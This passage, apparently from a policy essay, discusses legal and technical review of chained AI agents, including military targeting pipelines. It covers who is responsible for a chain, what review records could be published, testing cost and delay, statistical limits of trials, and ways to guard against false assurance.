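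For commercial AI agents, the company that assembles the system should be responsible, because it knows how the parts connect. If a bank links an agent that reads loan applications to one that sets interest rates, the bank would test the connection, and an outside auditor could act as the second reviewer. The legal standards would come from fields such as lending and discrimination law instead of international humanitarian law.

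*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends basing the criteria for releasing an agent on its autonomy, its abilities and the sensitivity of its setting. An agent that books meeting rooms might need only a short checklist rather than a full review. If several companies run parts of a chain, their contracts should make one of them responsible for the whole chain. Otherwise, each may test only its own part.

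### What could be published?

Besides explaining how they review pipelines, states could publish a short record of each review that gives its date, its expiry date, whether engineers tested the whole chain and how many independent trials they ran. Readers could use the number of trials to work out the strongest claim the tests could support. If a ministry reported 50 trials, they would know that even if none had failed, the tests could not rule out a failure rate of about 6 per cent. The ministry could keep secret the actual failures and the faults it inserted.

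Companies could usually publish more, including error rates at the hand-overs, because fewer of their systems face an enemy looking for weaknesses. They might still have to withhold details that would help fraudsters or hackers.

### Cost and delay

The officers' time would probably be the most expensive part. At four minutes each, the 4,800 trials a year would take 320 hours, or 40 eight-hour shifts. Engineers would also have to establish what every object in the test images really was, which could take much longer.

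The air force could reduce the burden of testing in several ways. Computers can repeat the trials of the four programs overnight, so officers would be needed only for trials that concern human judgement. An automatic block on outdated estimates could replace many trials of that failure, although engineers would have to test the block. The air force could also allow fewer versions of each program. If it still could not gather enough evidence for a broad approval, it could seek a narrower one.

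Delay is a more serious objection in wartime, when a useful system may save soldiers' lives and sometimes civilians'. But the trials themselves need not take years. If one officer's shift covers 10,000 objects, reaching 300 approved targets takes a little over three shifts and reaching 3,000 takes about 33, provided the test data already exist.

In an emergency, reviewers could approve a limited use, such as immediate strikes on isolated vehicles, for 30 days while testing continues. Commanders might come to depend on the pipeline and press for extensions. If each approval expired automatically, they would at least have to ask someone to sign a new one.

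### False assurance

A thorough file could make commanders trust a pipeline more than the evidence justifies. Drawing on experience in safety-critical industries, the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case argue that behavioural tests alone cannot justify a high-stakes decision if nobody understands the system's internal workings. By that argument, even 3,000 clean trials would not be enough without an understanding of how the pipeline works internally.

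Those reviewers also wrote three counter-cases, each attacking a part of the argument that the conclusion depended on. The second lawyer in a pipeline review could work with an engineer to write a counter-case, so that a second signature would be evidence that someone had tried to find mistakes. The official who decides would have to answer the counter-case in writing.

Reviewers also need to be able to record that the evidence is inconclusive. *AgentAssay* (2026) allows a test to end in a pass, a fail or an inconclusive verdict. In one example, an agent must succeed at least 85 per cent of the time, but after 50 trials its true success rate could still be as low as 79 per cent, so the verdict is inconclusive. A legal reviewer who has to decide before the system is used could respond to that verdict by withholding approval or limiting approval to uses with better evidence.

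These measures make overconfidence less likely, but they do not determine how many mistakes are acceptable. International humanitarian law sets no figure, and Goussac and Liivoja stress that a legal review applies existing law and cannot create new standards.
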